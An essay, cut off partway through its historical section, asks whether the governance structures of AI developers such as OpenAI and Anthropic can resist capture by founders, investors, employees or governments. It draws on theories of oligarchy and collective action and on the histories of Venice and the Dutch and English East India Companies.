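# Can the governance structures of AI companies resist capture by narrow elites over time?

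## Capture, control and the three legal structures

Corporate governance is the set of rules that determine who directs a company, who can replace them and whose interests they must serve. In most large companies, the shareholders elect a board of directors, the board hires the managers, and everyone works mainly for the shareholders' profit. Two leading developers of artificial intelligence (AI) depart from this pattern. A charity controls the business of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. At Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, most of the directors are elected by a trust whose members own no part of the company.

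Both companies present these arrangements as safeguards. When OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, its chair, Bret Taylor (2025), described the charity's control in *Built to benefit everyone* as "keeping our mission at the center". Anthropic states in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which a company files with the US securities regulator before selling shares to the public, that the trust's job is to help the company balance profit against public benefit responsibly.

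Whether such promises hold affects both a large sum of money and control over AI. The charity above OpenAI, the OpenAI Foundation, had interests in the company worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). *The Law of the Corporation as AI Law* (2026), a conference presentation on company law, argues that the most consequential decisions about AI happen inside corporations: what to train, how to test it, when to release it and who gets access. If that is right, whoever controls the company makes those decisions. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has argued that a handful of companies or governments should not control AI, as Business Today's *OpenAI files for IPO, says AI should not concentrate power* (2026) reported. OpenAI is one of those companies, so its legal form, like Anthropic's,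 has to restrain both the people who wrote it and their successors.

### What capture means

Capture happens when a small group gains lasting control of an institution and uses the institution for the group's own ends instead of its stated purpose. Control alone is not enough. A founder who holds most of the votes and uses them to pursue the declared mission has not captured the company, and neither has a faction that wins one board vote and loses the next. Concentrated control is still a warning sign, because if the founder's aims change, nobody else has enough votes to block the change.

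Ordinary mission drift can lead to the same result without any captor. Suppose a developer cuts a week from its safety tests because a rival has released a new model, then cuts another week, and after some years the tests mean little. A rough way to tell drift from capture is to imagine replacing the people in charge. Their successors would probably make the same choices under drift, because they would face the same competitors, but would change the company's course under capture. Captors therefore have good reason to make themselves hard to replace. The two mix in practice, since a group that profits from drift has little reason to stop it.

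Bad judgement is a separate failing. Directors who sincerely serve the mission can still misread the evidence or pick the wrong chief executive. A sound structure survives these mistakes if someone else can see them and has the power to correct them.

The more familiar term is regulatory capture, in which an industry gains undue influence over the government agency that is supposed to police it. *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014) defines it strictly, as regulation "consistently or repeatedly directed away from the public interest" and towards the industry's, by the industry's own "intent and action" (quoted in New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?*). Two of these requirements also apply well to a company's boardroom: there must be a pattern, since one bad decision proves little, and somebody must have brought it about.

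Their definition also needs a standard for the public interest, which people disagree about. Carpenter, writing in ProMarket, suggested using the purposes that legislators have written into statute. For a company, the natural counterpart is the purpose in its charter. This is a weaker standard, because a company's founders write its charter themselves, whereas a statute has passed through a legislature and often through the courts. The AI developers have also written their purposes loosely. Anthropic's is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity", and OpenAI's is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI about as capable as people across the board, benefits everyone. Many self-serving decisions would be consistent with either purpose. Capture can also be partial. Moss and Carpenter call it "neither absolute nor uni-dimensional",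 and a company could likewise serve its mission faithfully in one department while a small group runs another for its own benefit.

### Who might do the capturing

Founders are the obvious candidates to capture an AI company. They would gain secure positions, wealth and the power to steer a technology they believe will remake the world. Wealth may matter least to them. Anthropic's seven co-founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their shares, yet the company's listing plan gives them jointly 50.1% of the vote on most matters that go to shareholders (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). Founders who give away a fortune can still come to see their own continued control as part of the mission.

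Investors would gain higher returns, most simply through faster releases and less spending on work that earns no money. Some also want the technology. Microsoft, which held roughly 27% of OpenAI's business in October 2025, sells its own AI products, and Amazon and Google are both shareholders and business partners of Anthropic. Employees with shares also benefit from a high share price and an early chance to sell. They have unusual leverage because a developer that loses its researchers loses most of what makes it valuable.

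Capture is subtler when a board or trust is self-perpetuating, meaning its members choose their own successors. One circle of friends or one school of thought could gradually come to control it without anybody breaking a rule. Anthropic stresses that its trustees hold no equity and take no share of the profits, which removes the most obvious motive for capture. Trustees could still be motivated by influence, prestige or the chance to impose their own view of what is good for humanity.

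By controlling an AI company, governments would gain military and intelligence capabilities, an economic advantage over rivals and perhaps a means of watching or persuading their own citizens. They can press a company through contracts, licences and threats of prosecution. But government officials are also the most likely outside enforcers, meaning people outside the governing group who have the legal right and the means to make it keep its rules. For example, the attorneys general of California and Delaware spent almost a year negotiating the terms of OpenAI's reorganisation. A structure that shut governments out entirely would lose that protection.

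These groups can also combine. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reads the listing documents as allowing Anthropic's founders and employees to overrule the trust if they act together. A structure that looks safe against each group alone may therefore not be safe against two of them combined.

### How a company is controlled

A company's basic document is its charter, called a certificate of incorporation in Delaware, where most large American companies register. The charter states the company's purpose, creates its shares and sets out what holders of each kind may do. It leaves running the business to a board of directors, which hires and dismisses the chief executive and approves the largest decisions. Shareholders elect the directors and vote on a few major matters, such as a merger, but do not manage the company.

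Whoever elects the directors therefore controls the company indirectly. The power to remove directors matters just as much, because a director usually cannot defy the people who appointed him unless he has a secure term, and then only until it ends.

Each share ordinarily carries one vote, so investors who own more shares have more votes, but a charter can create classes of shares with different rights. One class may have ten votes a share and another none. Multiple classes have become common. Of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States in 2025, 15 had more than one class, according to figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter that Lichtenberg cites. Founders generally use share classes to keep control after selling most of the company, but share classes can also protect a mission. A charter can give a single share no claim on profits and the right to elect most of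 the board. The company can then give that share to a mission guardian, a person or body with the power to put the mission ahead of investors' wishes. Anthropic's listing plan uses share classes for both purposes.

Directors also owe a fiduciary duty, a legal obligation to act with care and loyalty for the company and its shareholders rather than themselves. Courts enforce it, usually when shareholders sue, but Delaware judges rarely overturn an honest and informed business decision. The duty includes watching over risks that are critical to the business, which *The Law of the Corporation as AI Law* describes as requiring "attention without specifying conclusions". The duty works well against a director who steals or neglects the job, but much less well against a board that slowly changes its aims and has minutes and legal advice to support every step.

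All of this depends on who can amend the rules. In an ordinary Delaware company, the board proposes a change to the charter and holders of a majority of the votes approve it. A class of shareholders whose special rights would suffer normally gets a separate vote. A right to appoint directors is worth little if other people can vote it away. But a rule that nobody can change locks in its drafters' mistakes, along with any bad guardian. As a compromise, some companies have a failsafe that lets a large majority of shareholders change or end a guardian's powers.

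### The three structures

Under nonprofit control, a charity appoints the directors of a profit-making company. The charity has no owners. Its own directors must serve its charitable purpose and commonly choose their successors, and a state attorney general can take them to court. OpenAI is the main AI developer with this structure. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, its charity, the OpenAI Foundation, appoints every director of the operating company, OpenAI Group, and can replace them at any time. The Foundation also owned 26% of the company when the reorganisation closed. Bracy, a critic of the reorganisation, points out in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* (2026) that control comes from a separate special share, so the Foundation could sell its 26% and still choose the board. Accounts conflict on whether the Foundation alone can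 dismiss directors. Delaware's attorney general said it can, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*, while the campaign group Not For Private Gain says the right to appoint is exclusive but the right to dismiss is shared.

A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a public benefit named in its charter. OpenAI Group and Anthropic are both PBCs, and Anthropic was on course to become the most valuable company with that status, according to The Irish Times' *After Anthropic's public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026). The form protects directors who turn down profit for the sake of the mission, but it does little to compel them to do so, because the law doesn't say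 how much weight each interest should get. It also doesn't change how directors are elected, so voting shareholders who care only about profit can elect directors who feel the same way.

The trustees of a purpose trust hold property to advance a purpose, whereas those of an ordinary trust hold it for named people, such as a donor's children. The main example in AI is Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), which holds one special share that lets its trustees elect and remove a majority of the company's directors. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, by Morley, Berger and Simmerman, the lawyers who designed the trust, explains that the company picked the first trustees, that the trustees in office appoint all later ones after consulting the company, and that each serves a one-year term. As first designed, the trust also had a failsafe for shareholders. The company and groups of long-standing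 shareholders, both close to the possible captors, could enforce the trust agreement in court, but an attorney general was not given that right.

Microsoft, Meta and Google's owner, Alphabet, are ordinary listed companies, though the founders of Alphabet and Meta hold shares with extra votes. Elon Musk's xAI, now part of his rocket company SpaceX, was a PBC for about a year before it became a standard corporation under his control.

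### Institutions, junctures and two kinds of power

Much of the thinking about how small groups take over institutions comes from the study of countries. Daron Acemoglu, Simon Johnson and James Robinson, who won the 2024 Nobel prize in economics for work on why some nations grow rich, distinguish extractive institutions from inclusive ones. Extractive institutions have rules that let a small group take wealth or power from everyone else. Inclusive institutions protect the property of people in general, give the majority a say and limit what those at the top can do. Extractive rules are more likely where a narrow elite holds political power, according to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Scientific Background to the Sveriges Riksbank Prize in Economic Sciences* (2024). These terms are harder to apply to a company, since it exists partly to enrich its owners, and unhappy shareholders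 can sell. They fit better when a developer has promised to benefit humanity, because most people hold no shares in it and have no vote.

Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson (2005), in *Institutions as a Fundamental Cause of Long-Run Growth*, also distinguish formal (de jure) power, which the rules grant, from actual (de facto) power, which comes from money, organisation, skills or force. Medieval peasants had no formal power but occasionally managed a revolt. Over time, people with actual power try to rewrite the rules to give themselves formal power too. This gap between formal and actual power has already appeared at AI companies, most famously in November 2023, when OpenAI's board had the right to dismiss Altman and did so, but had to take him back after more than 700 employees revolted.

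Capoccia and Kelemen's *The Study of Critical Junctures* describes long periods of stable rules interrupted by brief phases of flux. In these phases, called critical junctures, people can rewrite the rules, and the effects last long afterwards. OpenAI's reorganisation in 2025 and both companies' plans to sell shares to the public look like candidates, but nobody can be sure yet, because a change counts as a critical juncture only if its effects last.

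### What the evidence can show

Theory can describe the steps by which a small group takes over and the conditions that make each step easier, but not how often this happens. Histories of chartered companies and republics show real people taking those steps in order, with their motives on record. However, historians write more about dramatic collapses than about institutions that kept running honestly, and readers who search for a precedent can find one for almost any claim.

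Statistical studies and experiments give better evidence of how often something happens, and sometimes of what causes it. Acemoglu and his colleagues, for instance, treated European colonisation as a natural experiment in which historical accident gave similar places different institutions. The Nobel committee still found the exact effect of institutions on income hard to quantify, and colonies differ greatly from AI companies. Companies that foundations have controlled for generations, such as the Danish brewer Carlsberg, are much closer to AI companies in legal form. However, few of them have faced anything like the sums of money or the speed of change in AI, and foundation-controlled companies that failed early are easy to overlook.

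Where the developers' own documents are public, they show exactly who holds formal power. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), noted that the agreement governing Anthropic's trust was still private in early October 2026. Documents reveal little about actual power. The best evidence of that is what boards, founders, investors and staff did when they disagreed, but the record is short, since Anthropic's trust dates from 2023 and OpenAI's present structure from October 2025. Neither has yet had to outlast the people who set it up.

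## Theories of how institutions fall to a narrow group

### Michels's iron law of oligarchy

In 1911, the German sociologist Robert Michels published the best-known theory of how a few people come to control an organisation. He belonged to the Social Democratic Party, then the largest and richest socialist party in the world. The party was a hard test for a theory of minority rule because it claimed to run itself democratically and promised to govern Germany the same way.

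In *Oligarchy*, an extract from his book *Political Parties*, Michels starts his argument with the size of organizations. Ten thousand members cannot meet often, hear one another or settle every dispute, so they choose delegates. At first they control the delegates closely. In the early days of the Italian farm workers' movement, a league's chief needed four-fifths of the votes to win office, and its negotiators needed every member's signature before they could discuss wages. Many early English unions rotated the job or drew lots for it.

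As the work gets harder, it takes skill in bargaining, drafting rules and speaking in public, so members stop leaving it to chance who does it. The German party opened a school for officials in Berlin. Of its 141 students in 1910–11, 40 went back to manual labour, and the rest already had posts in the movement or got one as soon as the course ended. Officials also learn things that members don't know, and they control the party's newspapers. Members with jobs of their own come to depend on the officials.

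Michels summed up how leaders come to dominate organizations as "Who says organization, says oligarchy." A leader whom nobody can replace can get his way by threatening to resign. In 1906, 24 of the 27 socialist deputies in the Italian parliament resigned in a dispute with party members over a general strike, and voters re-elected all but three. Leaders who hold office long enough come to regard the post as their own property. Michels found German branches where leaders took turns nominating one another as congress delegates, often without the members noticing.

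The process Michels described is closer to mission drift than to a seizure of power. According to Drochon's *Robert Michels, the iron law of oligarchy and dynamic democracy* (2020), Michels thought that party leaders meant well but came to treat the survival of the party, which also paid their wages, as an end in itself.

The people who oversee a company can come to depend on its managers in the same way. Directors and trustees who don't work at the company learn most of what they know about it from its executives. By Michels's reasoning, actual power should move towards the executives, whatever the charter says. His point about indispensable leaders applied at OpenAI, where the board had to take Altman back.

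### Does the iron law explain too much?

Critics have long complained that no event could count against Michels's iron law of oligarchy. If leaders defy the members, Michels sees oligarchy; if they give way, he calls their submission feigned; and if the members throw them out, he expects the replacements to form a new oligarchy. The American sociologist Seymour Martin Lipset, whom Drochon quotes, objected that Michels proved democracy impossible "by definition", because he counted any separation between leaders and followers as a denial of democracy.

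The word "oligarchy" is also a problem. Cassinelli, in *The Law of Oligarchy* (1953), points out that Michels never defined it, and that he slid from claiming that members cannot control their leaders to claiming that leaders exploit them. Only exploitation amounts to capture, and the German party's leaders may not have exploited their members. Michels accused them of betraying the revolution for modest reforms, but most of the rank and file seem to have wanted those reforms. His mentor, Max Weber, also told him that domination runs in both directions, since a shoemaker has power over a customer who cannot make shoes, and the customer, who pays, has power over the shoemaker.

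Michels also proposed a narrower, testable version of the law, in which leaders' power grows in direct proportion to the organisation. If that is right, no large, well-established organisation should have members who regularly vote their leaders out. The American typographers' union, where two parties took turns in office, appears to have been an exception. The theory therefore fails as a universal law, but there could still be a strong tendency with a few exceptions. In the German original, Michels wrote of a "tendency" to oligarchy, but the English translation dropped the word.

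Even the tendency rests on limited evidence. Michels knew the party largely through its Marburg branch, made up mainly of craftsmen who, Drochon suggests, deferred to university men like him. In the early English edition, Michels also named two forces that counter the tendency: members educated enough to criticise their leaders, and competition between parties. He had dropped this list by 1925 and later supported Mussolini.

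### Why five insiders can beat five hundred outsiders

Michels thought members were too passive and ill-informed to take back control. The American economist Mancur Olson, in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), gave a reason why even alert and well-informed people might not try.

Suppose that five insiders can change a company's rules to gain a total of 100 at the expense of 500 outsiders. Each insider gains 20 and each outsider loses 0.2. Acting, such as by hiring a lawyer or reading several hundred pages of filings, costs each person 1. An insider who succeeds comes out 19 ahead, so acting is worthwhile even with a one-in-ten chance of changing the result. An outsider who acts alone spends 1 to save 0.2, even if certain to win. The insiders therefore act and the outsiders do nothing, although each group has 100 at stake.

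Better information wouldn't solve this. If a single lawyer costing 1 could stop the change, each outsider would need to contribute only 0.002. But each would do better by letting the others pay, since he benefits whether or not he contributes. Olson identified a few solutions. A group can compel its members to contribute, as governments do through taxes, or offer them something private in return, such as a union's insurance scheme. Or one member may have so much at stake that he acts alone. In this example, an outsider who bore a tenth of the loss would pay 1 to save 10. An attorney general is a solution by compulsion, because taxpayers already fund the office and nobody has to volunteer. This is a strong theoretical argument for having an outside enforcer.

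Insiders are also tempted to leave the burden to others, but less strongly. A larger group size can help or hurt, because each member contributes less but there are more members. The result also depends on the burden of acting. If it fell from 1 to 0.1, even a lone outsider who was sure of winning would gain by acting, so easy ways to vote, complain or sue help the larger side.

Olson's logic is incomplete because members of large, scattered groups often vote, march and donate voluntarily, even when the benefit to each is worth less than the effort. For example, campaigners with no shares in OpenAI pressed California to intervene in its reorganisation. Many people act because they think something is wrong, a motive Olson's calculation leaves out. His argument is probably more reliable over decades than over months, since outrage fades while insiders still stand to make the same gain.

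### When new rules leave the outcome unchanged

Even if outsiders win and rewrite the rules, the old elite may still get much of what it wants. Acemoglu and Robinson observe in *The Persistence and Change of Institutions in the Americas* that particular institutions can vary a lot within a century, so anyone who thinks institutions persist must explain how the results stay the same while the rules change. Their mathematical model in *Persistence of Power, Elites, and Institutions* (2008) offers an explanation.

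The model has two groups, a small elite and a much larger body of citizens, who live in either a democracy or a nondemocracy. In each period, each person decides how much to spend on their group's actual power, for example through lobbying, bribery or hired force. Chance then determines how well the citizens organise. In a democracy, the citizens also get a fixed advantage, which represents their formal power. The stronger group sets the economic rules for that period, choosing either competitive wages or wages that the elite holds down. It also chooses the political system for the next period.

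In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, only the elite spends money on political power because, as Olson argued, its members are few and each has far more to gain. They spend until another unit of money would bring in no more than it costs. Democracy gives citizens an advantage in power, but it does not change the price of influence or what the elite gains by winning, so the elite spends enough extra to offset that advantage and keep the same chance of victory. If the advantage is h, one unit of money buys f units of power and the elite has M members, each member spends an extra h/(f × M). With an advantage of 10, five members and one unit of power per unit of money, each member spends 2 more. Acemoglu and Robinson call this result invariance, meaning that the odds of low wages are the same under democracy as before.

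Their main example is the American South. After the Civil War, the United States abolished slavery and gave former slaves the vote, but landowners kept the plantation system going by limiting workers' freedom to move, stripping them of the vote, and using intimidation and lynching. Effective reform took almost another hundred years. They think England changed more after 1688 because Parliament gained power while the country abolished old trading monopolies and privileges. These two histories illustrate the model but do not test it, since other explanations also fit them.

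The elite can fully cancel a democratic reform only under demanding assumptions. The citizens must greatly outnumber the elite, and control must be lucrative enough to be worth buying. Money must buy as much influence after the reform as before, each extra unit of influence must cost the same as the last, and democracy must add a fixed amount to the citizens' strength. If money buys less influence in a democracy, or if influence becomes more expensive as people buy more of it, the elite recovers only part of what it lost and the reform does some good.

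Citizens may have such a large advantage that, even in their worst-organised year, they would beat an elite that spent nothing. A little spending then gains the elite nothing, and it may either give up for good or keep fighting, depending on what everyone expects. When the citizens' advantage is smaller, strengthening them can backfire. The elite then has more to fear from democracy, so it spends more to avoid it and, in the version of the model with full cancellation, wins more often. A weak safeguard could therefore be worse than none, though this result depends heavily on the assumptions.

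In a variant of the model, overturning the political system takes more power than setting economic policy. Democracy can then last a long time while the elite gets its preferred policy even more often than it would without democracy. Acemoglu and Robinson call this "captured democracy" and concede that the result also depends on particular mathematical assumptions. Similarly, a company could keep its mission statement and trust intact while its decisions increasingly favour insiders, so the survival of a governance structure is poor evidence that it works.

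In the model, an elite is more likely to dominate if it is small, has a lot to gain and cares about the distant future. The founders of a leading AI company fit this description unusually well. The model also implies that new formal rules should be paired with measures that reduce what an elite gains by dominating or make influence harder to buy. For example, a mission guardian might be barred from taking shares or a later job from the company.

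If insiders fully offset their loss of formal power, a change in formal rules alone should never shift outcomes for long. But the general model also allows them to offset it partially or not at all, which makes the theory almost as hard to refute as Michels's law unless somebody measures the stakes and the price of influence beforehand. A prediction that is easier to check is that insiders who lose formal power but still have a lot to gain should start spending more on lobbying, lawyers and allies. If they don't, that is evidence against the theory. The model also assumes that the same people stay in the elite forever. Michels's account better fits Bolivia, Mexico and much of Africa after independence, where Acemoglu and Robinson acknowledge that new elites replaced the old and copied their worst practices.

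### Refusing a change that everyone likes

People sometimes have enough votes to make a change that would benefit them, but refuse because it would lead to further changes they don't want. Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin give an example in *Dynamics and Stability of Constitutions, Coalitions, and Clubs* (2012), in which an elite rules an absolute monarchy. Both the elite and the middle class would be better off under a constitutional monarchy, because the middle class would feel safe enough to invest. But the middle class would then hold power and move to full democracy, where the elite would lose its privileges. The elite foresees this and keeps the absolute monarchy.

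In one theory, a constitution is stable if no group with the power to change it prefers another stable constitution. This assumes that people anticipate later changes and give enough weight to the future. An impatient elite would accept constitutional monarchy for its immediate gains, even if it expected democracy to follow.

The same can happen on a company's board. Imagine five directors who choose their own successors and value this arrangement at 5. They would value adding six directors chosen by outsiders at 7, because the newcomers would bring expertise and public trust. But the newcomers would hold a majority on the board of eleven and could vote to let outsiders choose every director, which the original five value at only 2. The five refuse to add them because they could end up with 2 instead of 5. If letting outsiders choose every director required nine of the eleven votes, any three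 of the original directors could block it, and adding the newcomers would become acceptable to the five. Rules that are hard to amend can therefore make reform easier as well as harder.

Amendment rules also need to be judged by what a group can do in several steps. Suppose a charter requires 75% of the votes to abolish a mission guardian, but a bare majority can issue new shares with extra votes to its allies. That majority can issue the shares and then use the added votes to reach 75%. Structures can be compared by their smallest deciding group, the fewest people who can take a given decision together under the rules. In this example, the group that matters is the fewest people who can issue the new shares. Delaware law does prevent a bare majority from simply repealing the 75% requirement, because when a charter requires a larger majority than the statute does, only that larger majority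 can remove the requirement.

Concern about future decisions can also protect a guardian from being overruled. On Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic's employees could join the founders in overruling the trust. They might hesitate even if they disliked one of its decisions, because a weaker trust would leave the founders with more say over the next one. This protection fails if the employees plan to sell their shares and leave before that next decision.

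The theory would be less convincing if people often rejected changes they liked even when those changes would not affect who controlled later decisions, because ordinary caution or distrust would then explain the refusals better. This is hard for outsiders to check because directors rarely publish what they expect their successors to do.

### Promises without an enforcer

The elite and the middle class in that example could both gain if the middle class agreed to stop at constitutional monarchy, but nobody would have a reason to believe its promise. Economists call this the commitment problem. A ruler's promise is worth little unless someone else can enforce it. A king who borrows 100 and promises to repay 110 is better off keeping the money once he has it. Lenders know this and refuse to lend, so even a king who means to repay cannot borrow.

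Elites can make their promises more credible by giving away some power, as Acemoglu and Robinson argued in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000). Nineteenth-century elites who feared revolution could have promised to share their wealth, but they would have had little reason to keep the promise once the threat had passed. Extending the vote gave poorer people a lasting means of holding them to it. Employees of an AI company are likewise strongest in a crisis, when they can all threaten to leave at once. A promise they win then may mean little a year later unless they get it written into the charter and somebody can enforce it. In the 2008 model, however, even a formal right can lose its effect if the other side responds by building up its actual power.

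A company may keep a promise that no one can enforce in order to protect its reputation. Suppose that keeping its word earns a company 10 a year in goodwill from customers and employees. At a discount rate of 5%, that income is worth 200 today. The company will then keep a promise if breaking it would bring a one-off gain of 100, but not if the gain would be 1,000. Promises from AI developers therefore become less dependable as the gain from breaking them grows. A developer far ahead of its rivals would also need goodwill less than they do.

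Enforcers also need a reason to act. A right to sue achieves little if its holder cannot see the company's records, cannot afford the case or hopes to do business with the defendant. The theory's weak point is that it does not account for powerful people who, out of conscience, keep promises against their own interests for decades when nobody could punish them for stopping. Such people probably exist, but outsiders can rarely tell them apart from people protecting their reputation.

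### What the theories predict for three kinds of control

A self-perpetuating board has no electors who could vote it out, so it lacks the weak check that party members had on their leaders in Michels's account. If its members own no shares, they also gain nothing personally from opposing management, so only conviction will lead them to do it. Executives, investors and employees have much more at stake and every reason to court board members. The board will probably be reluctant to admit people who might outvote its current members. Together, the theories suggest that such a board will keep its formal powers for decades while executives make more and more of the real decisions. The theories would be weakened if such a board recruited known critics, or dismissed a popular chief executive without later having to reverse the decision.

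A founder whose shares carry special voting rights already has formal and actual power, so he has less need to wear down the rules or buy influence. He can also ignore investors who want quicker profits. A founder who believes in the mission may therefore defend it longer than any board would, but nobody can hold him to it. Change is more likely to come suddenly, when he changes his mind, dies or sells, than through slow drift. He is also likely to refuse to share his votes, even where sharing would make the company more valuable, because he fears what the new voters would do. It would be surprising if he handed control to an independent body without being under pressure.

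Where investors elect the board, Olson's logic suggests that small shareholders will leave oversight to a few large ones. Managers are easier to remove than under the other two arrangements, so it is harder for one person to become entrenched, unless shareholdings are so scattered that no shareholder makes the effort. The mission is least protected under this arrangement, because members of the public who would be harmed by a rushed release have no votes. The company may well keep its public purpose in the charter but spend less on it whenever a rival gets ahead. It would be evidence against these theories if an investor-elected board repeatedly gave up large profits for the mission when nobody could force it to.

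## Case histories of charters and republics

### Venice closes its Great Council

Medieval Venice was a republic with an elected head of state, the doge, but a few families held the office for two centuries. Every doge between 810 and 1032 was related to another doge. Puga and Trefler (2014), in *International Trade and Institutional Change*, argue that trade broke this pattern by making many merchants rich at about the same time. Prominent Venetians endorsed the doge's official documents, and the number of endorsers rose from 65 in 960 to 128 in 982. On average, 59% of them came from families that no earlier Venetian document had named. In 1032 a silk merchant became doge after a revolt, and from then on doges could not appoint their successors. In 1172, after a mob killed a doge whose expedition against Constantinople had failed, the leading merchants set up a parliament, the Great Council.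 Within about twenty years the doge could do very little without its approval.

A Venetian contract called the colleganza kept bringing new people into trade. An investor who stayed at home paid for a voyage and usually took 75% of the profit, while the merchant who sailed put in no money and took the other 25%. A man without capital could therefore become rich and then seek a seat on the council.

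Puga and Trefler tracked this turnover using the names of 8,178 council members from 1261 to 1296. Of the 162 families with seats in the early 1260s, 47 had none by the mid-1290s, while 50 new families held 13% of the seats. Even the Faliers, who had supplied two doges, slipped from sixth place to seventeenth.

The older families therefore had the most to gain from closing the council. Four motions to give them permanent control failed between 1286 and 1296, but one passed on 28 February 1297. Anyone who had sat in the previous four years could now keep his seat with the approval of 12 members of a smaller body, the Council of Forty, which the older families controlled. Newcomers faced much stricter requirements, and later laws tightened them further. By 1323 a man could sit only if his father and grandfather had sat.

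While Venice's Great Council was becoming a closed, hereditary body, it more than doubled in size, from about 415 members to about 950. Of the 257 families with seats in 1323, 107 had held none just before the closure. Puga and Trefler think the old families admitted them because they might otherwise have led a revolt. Judged by its size alone, the council would have seemed to be becoming more open.

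Some of those excluded took up arms in 1300 and 1310, though historians disagree about whether the closure caused the second revolt. The nobles responded by creating the Council of Ten, which had a secret membership and later its own police.

The nobles then used their political control to reserve the best trade for themselves. From the 1320s, only they could bid to operate the state's galleys, which carried silk, spices and other valuable goods. A 1324 law barred merchants from shipping goods worth more than their assessed wealth. Commoners took part in 51% of the surviving colleganza contracts from 1241–61, 27% of those from 1310–23, and only one of the 34 from 1324–42.

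Different notaries may have served different kinds of customers, so Puga and Trefler also looked at a single notary who worked both before and after the law. Commoners appeared in 7 of his 44 earlier contracts and 1 of his 34 later ones. That is a large fall, but only eight of the contracts involved commoners. The evidence for the later period is stronger. Between 1495 and 1529, 30 people from 17 noble families owned 38% of all galley shares.

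Venice is a clear case of capture. Its nobles took control mainly by restricting who could join the council. The republic survived until 1797, almost five centuries after the council closed its membership.

### The Dutch East India Company escapes its promises

In 1602 the States General, the assembly of the Dutch provinces, merged several rival trading firms into the Dutch East India Company. It gave the company a 21-year monopoly on Dutch trade with Asia and the right to build forts, keep soldiers and make treaties. The charter gave investors two main protections (Reynders and Gerritsen, *A Translation of the Charter of the Dutch East India Company*, 2009). The company had to hold a general audit every ten years, open to anyone, and any investor could withdraw his money after ten years.

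Investors had no shareholders' meeting and no vote. When a local branch lost a director, its remaining directors proposed three candidates, and the provincial government chose one. Directors served for life, and the charter gave nobody the power to dismiss them.

By 1609 the directors had good reason to avoid paying investors back. *The Formative Years of the Modern Corporation* (Gelderblom, de Jong and Jonker, 2012) reports that wages, food and ships for the company's wars in Asia were costing more than 400,000 guilders a year. If the company had to return its capital in 1612, nobody would want to pay for forts that would be useful only after that date. The States General also wanted the company to continue, because the company was fighting Spain and Portugal for the republic. *An admiralty for Asia* (2011), by the same historians, argues that the charter put the States General ahead of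 the shareholders from the beginning.

Isaac Le Maire, a large shareholder and former director, petitioned the government in 1609 to enforce the charter. He had the law on his side, but he was also planning a rival company and betting that the share price would fall. The government turned him down. The directors tried to calm other investors by announcing dividends worth 162.5% of the original capital, mostly payable in spices at the company's own prices. Many investors refused the spices and had to wait years for cash. In July 1612 the States General formally excused the company from returning its capital.

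The directors argued that anyone who wanted to leave could sell his shares. This was true, but a sale only passed the shares to somebody else. It did not threaten the directors as a withdrawal of capital would have, because it did not reduce the money they had to spend.

It's hard to call this first step capture, because permanent capital made the company stronger than its English rival and better able to fight Spain, which was part of its purpose. But the directors also learned that the government would support them when they broke the charter. *Shareholder Activism at the Dutch East India Company 1622* (De Jongh 2010) suggests that this made it harder for them to resist enriching themselves over the next decade. Part of their pay was 1% of the cost of fitting out each fleet, so they earned more when the company spent more on fleets.

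The directors failed to produce the second audit too, and in 1622 shareholders with almost 40% of the capital began a public campaign against them. In pamphlets, the shareholders accused the directors of self-dealing and demanded a say in choosing them. They also discouraged people from investing in the new Dutch West India Company, which the government was trying to launch. The province of Holland banned one pamphlet, offered 400 guilders for the name of its author or printer, and forbade the protesters to sue over their rights under the old charter.

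But the company's charter was about to expire, and the States General could attach conditions to a new one. The new charter, which took effect in 1623, made directors retire in rotation, let large shareholders help nominate new ones, and restricted directors' private deals with the company. It also created a committee of nine large shareholders to advise the directors and examine the yearly balance sheet. Other shareholders were to audit the old accounts.

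De Jongh describes how the directors got around most of these controls. In Amsterdam, they invited only friendly shareholders to the meeting that chose the city's four committee members. Committee members often hoped to become directors themselves, so they had a reason not to cause trouble. City magistrates could approve a director's sales to the company, but many directors were magistrates. The Amsterdam directors delayed the audit, refused access and said that papers were missing. In 1624 they removed the books and declared the matter closed.

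The protesters also wanted the committee to have votes on the company's main board. Six of the seven provinces agreed, but Holland, where many directors held political office, blocked the change. In 1625 the States General needed the company's help in disputes with France and England, so it stopped pressing for the accounts. The company made large profits over the next decades, and the shareholders lost interest in reform.

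During the same period, the directors ended their personal liability for the company's debts without changing the charter. Those debts had passed 8 million guilders by March 1623. In 1622 one branch began to issue bonds that were signed by bookkeepers and left out the usual pledge of the signer's person and goods. In October 1623 the Amsterdam directors declared that nobody who signed a bond was personally liable for it. Gelderblom and colleagues see the company's legal form as the product of many such improvised fixes rather than of a plan.

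These shareholders organised, although Olson's theory predicts that scattered shareholders will fail to. They still lost, because the States General, the only body that could have enforced their demands, was full of the directors' friends and needed the company's help. A government that relies on an AI developer for its defence could be in a similar position. Timing also mattered, because the States General had the most leverage before it granted the new charter, just as state officials had the most leverage over OpenAI before they accepted its 2025 restructuring.

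### The English East India Company and the price of renewal

Elizabeth I chartered the English East India Company in 1600 with a 15-year monopoly. Its members had far more formal power than Dutch investors. They elected the company's leaders every year and could dismiss them early, and at first each member had one vote regardless of how much he invested, as de Jongh notes. The company still depended on the Crown, and later on Parliament, to extend its monopoly.

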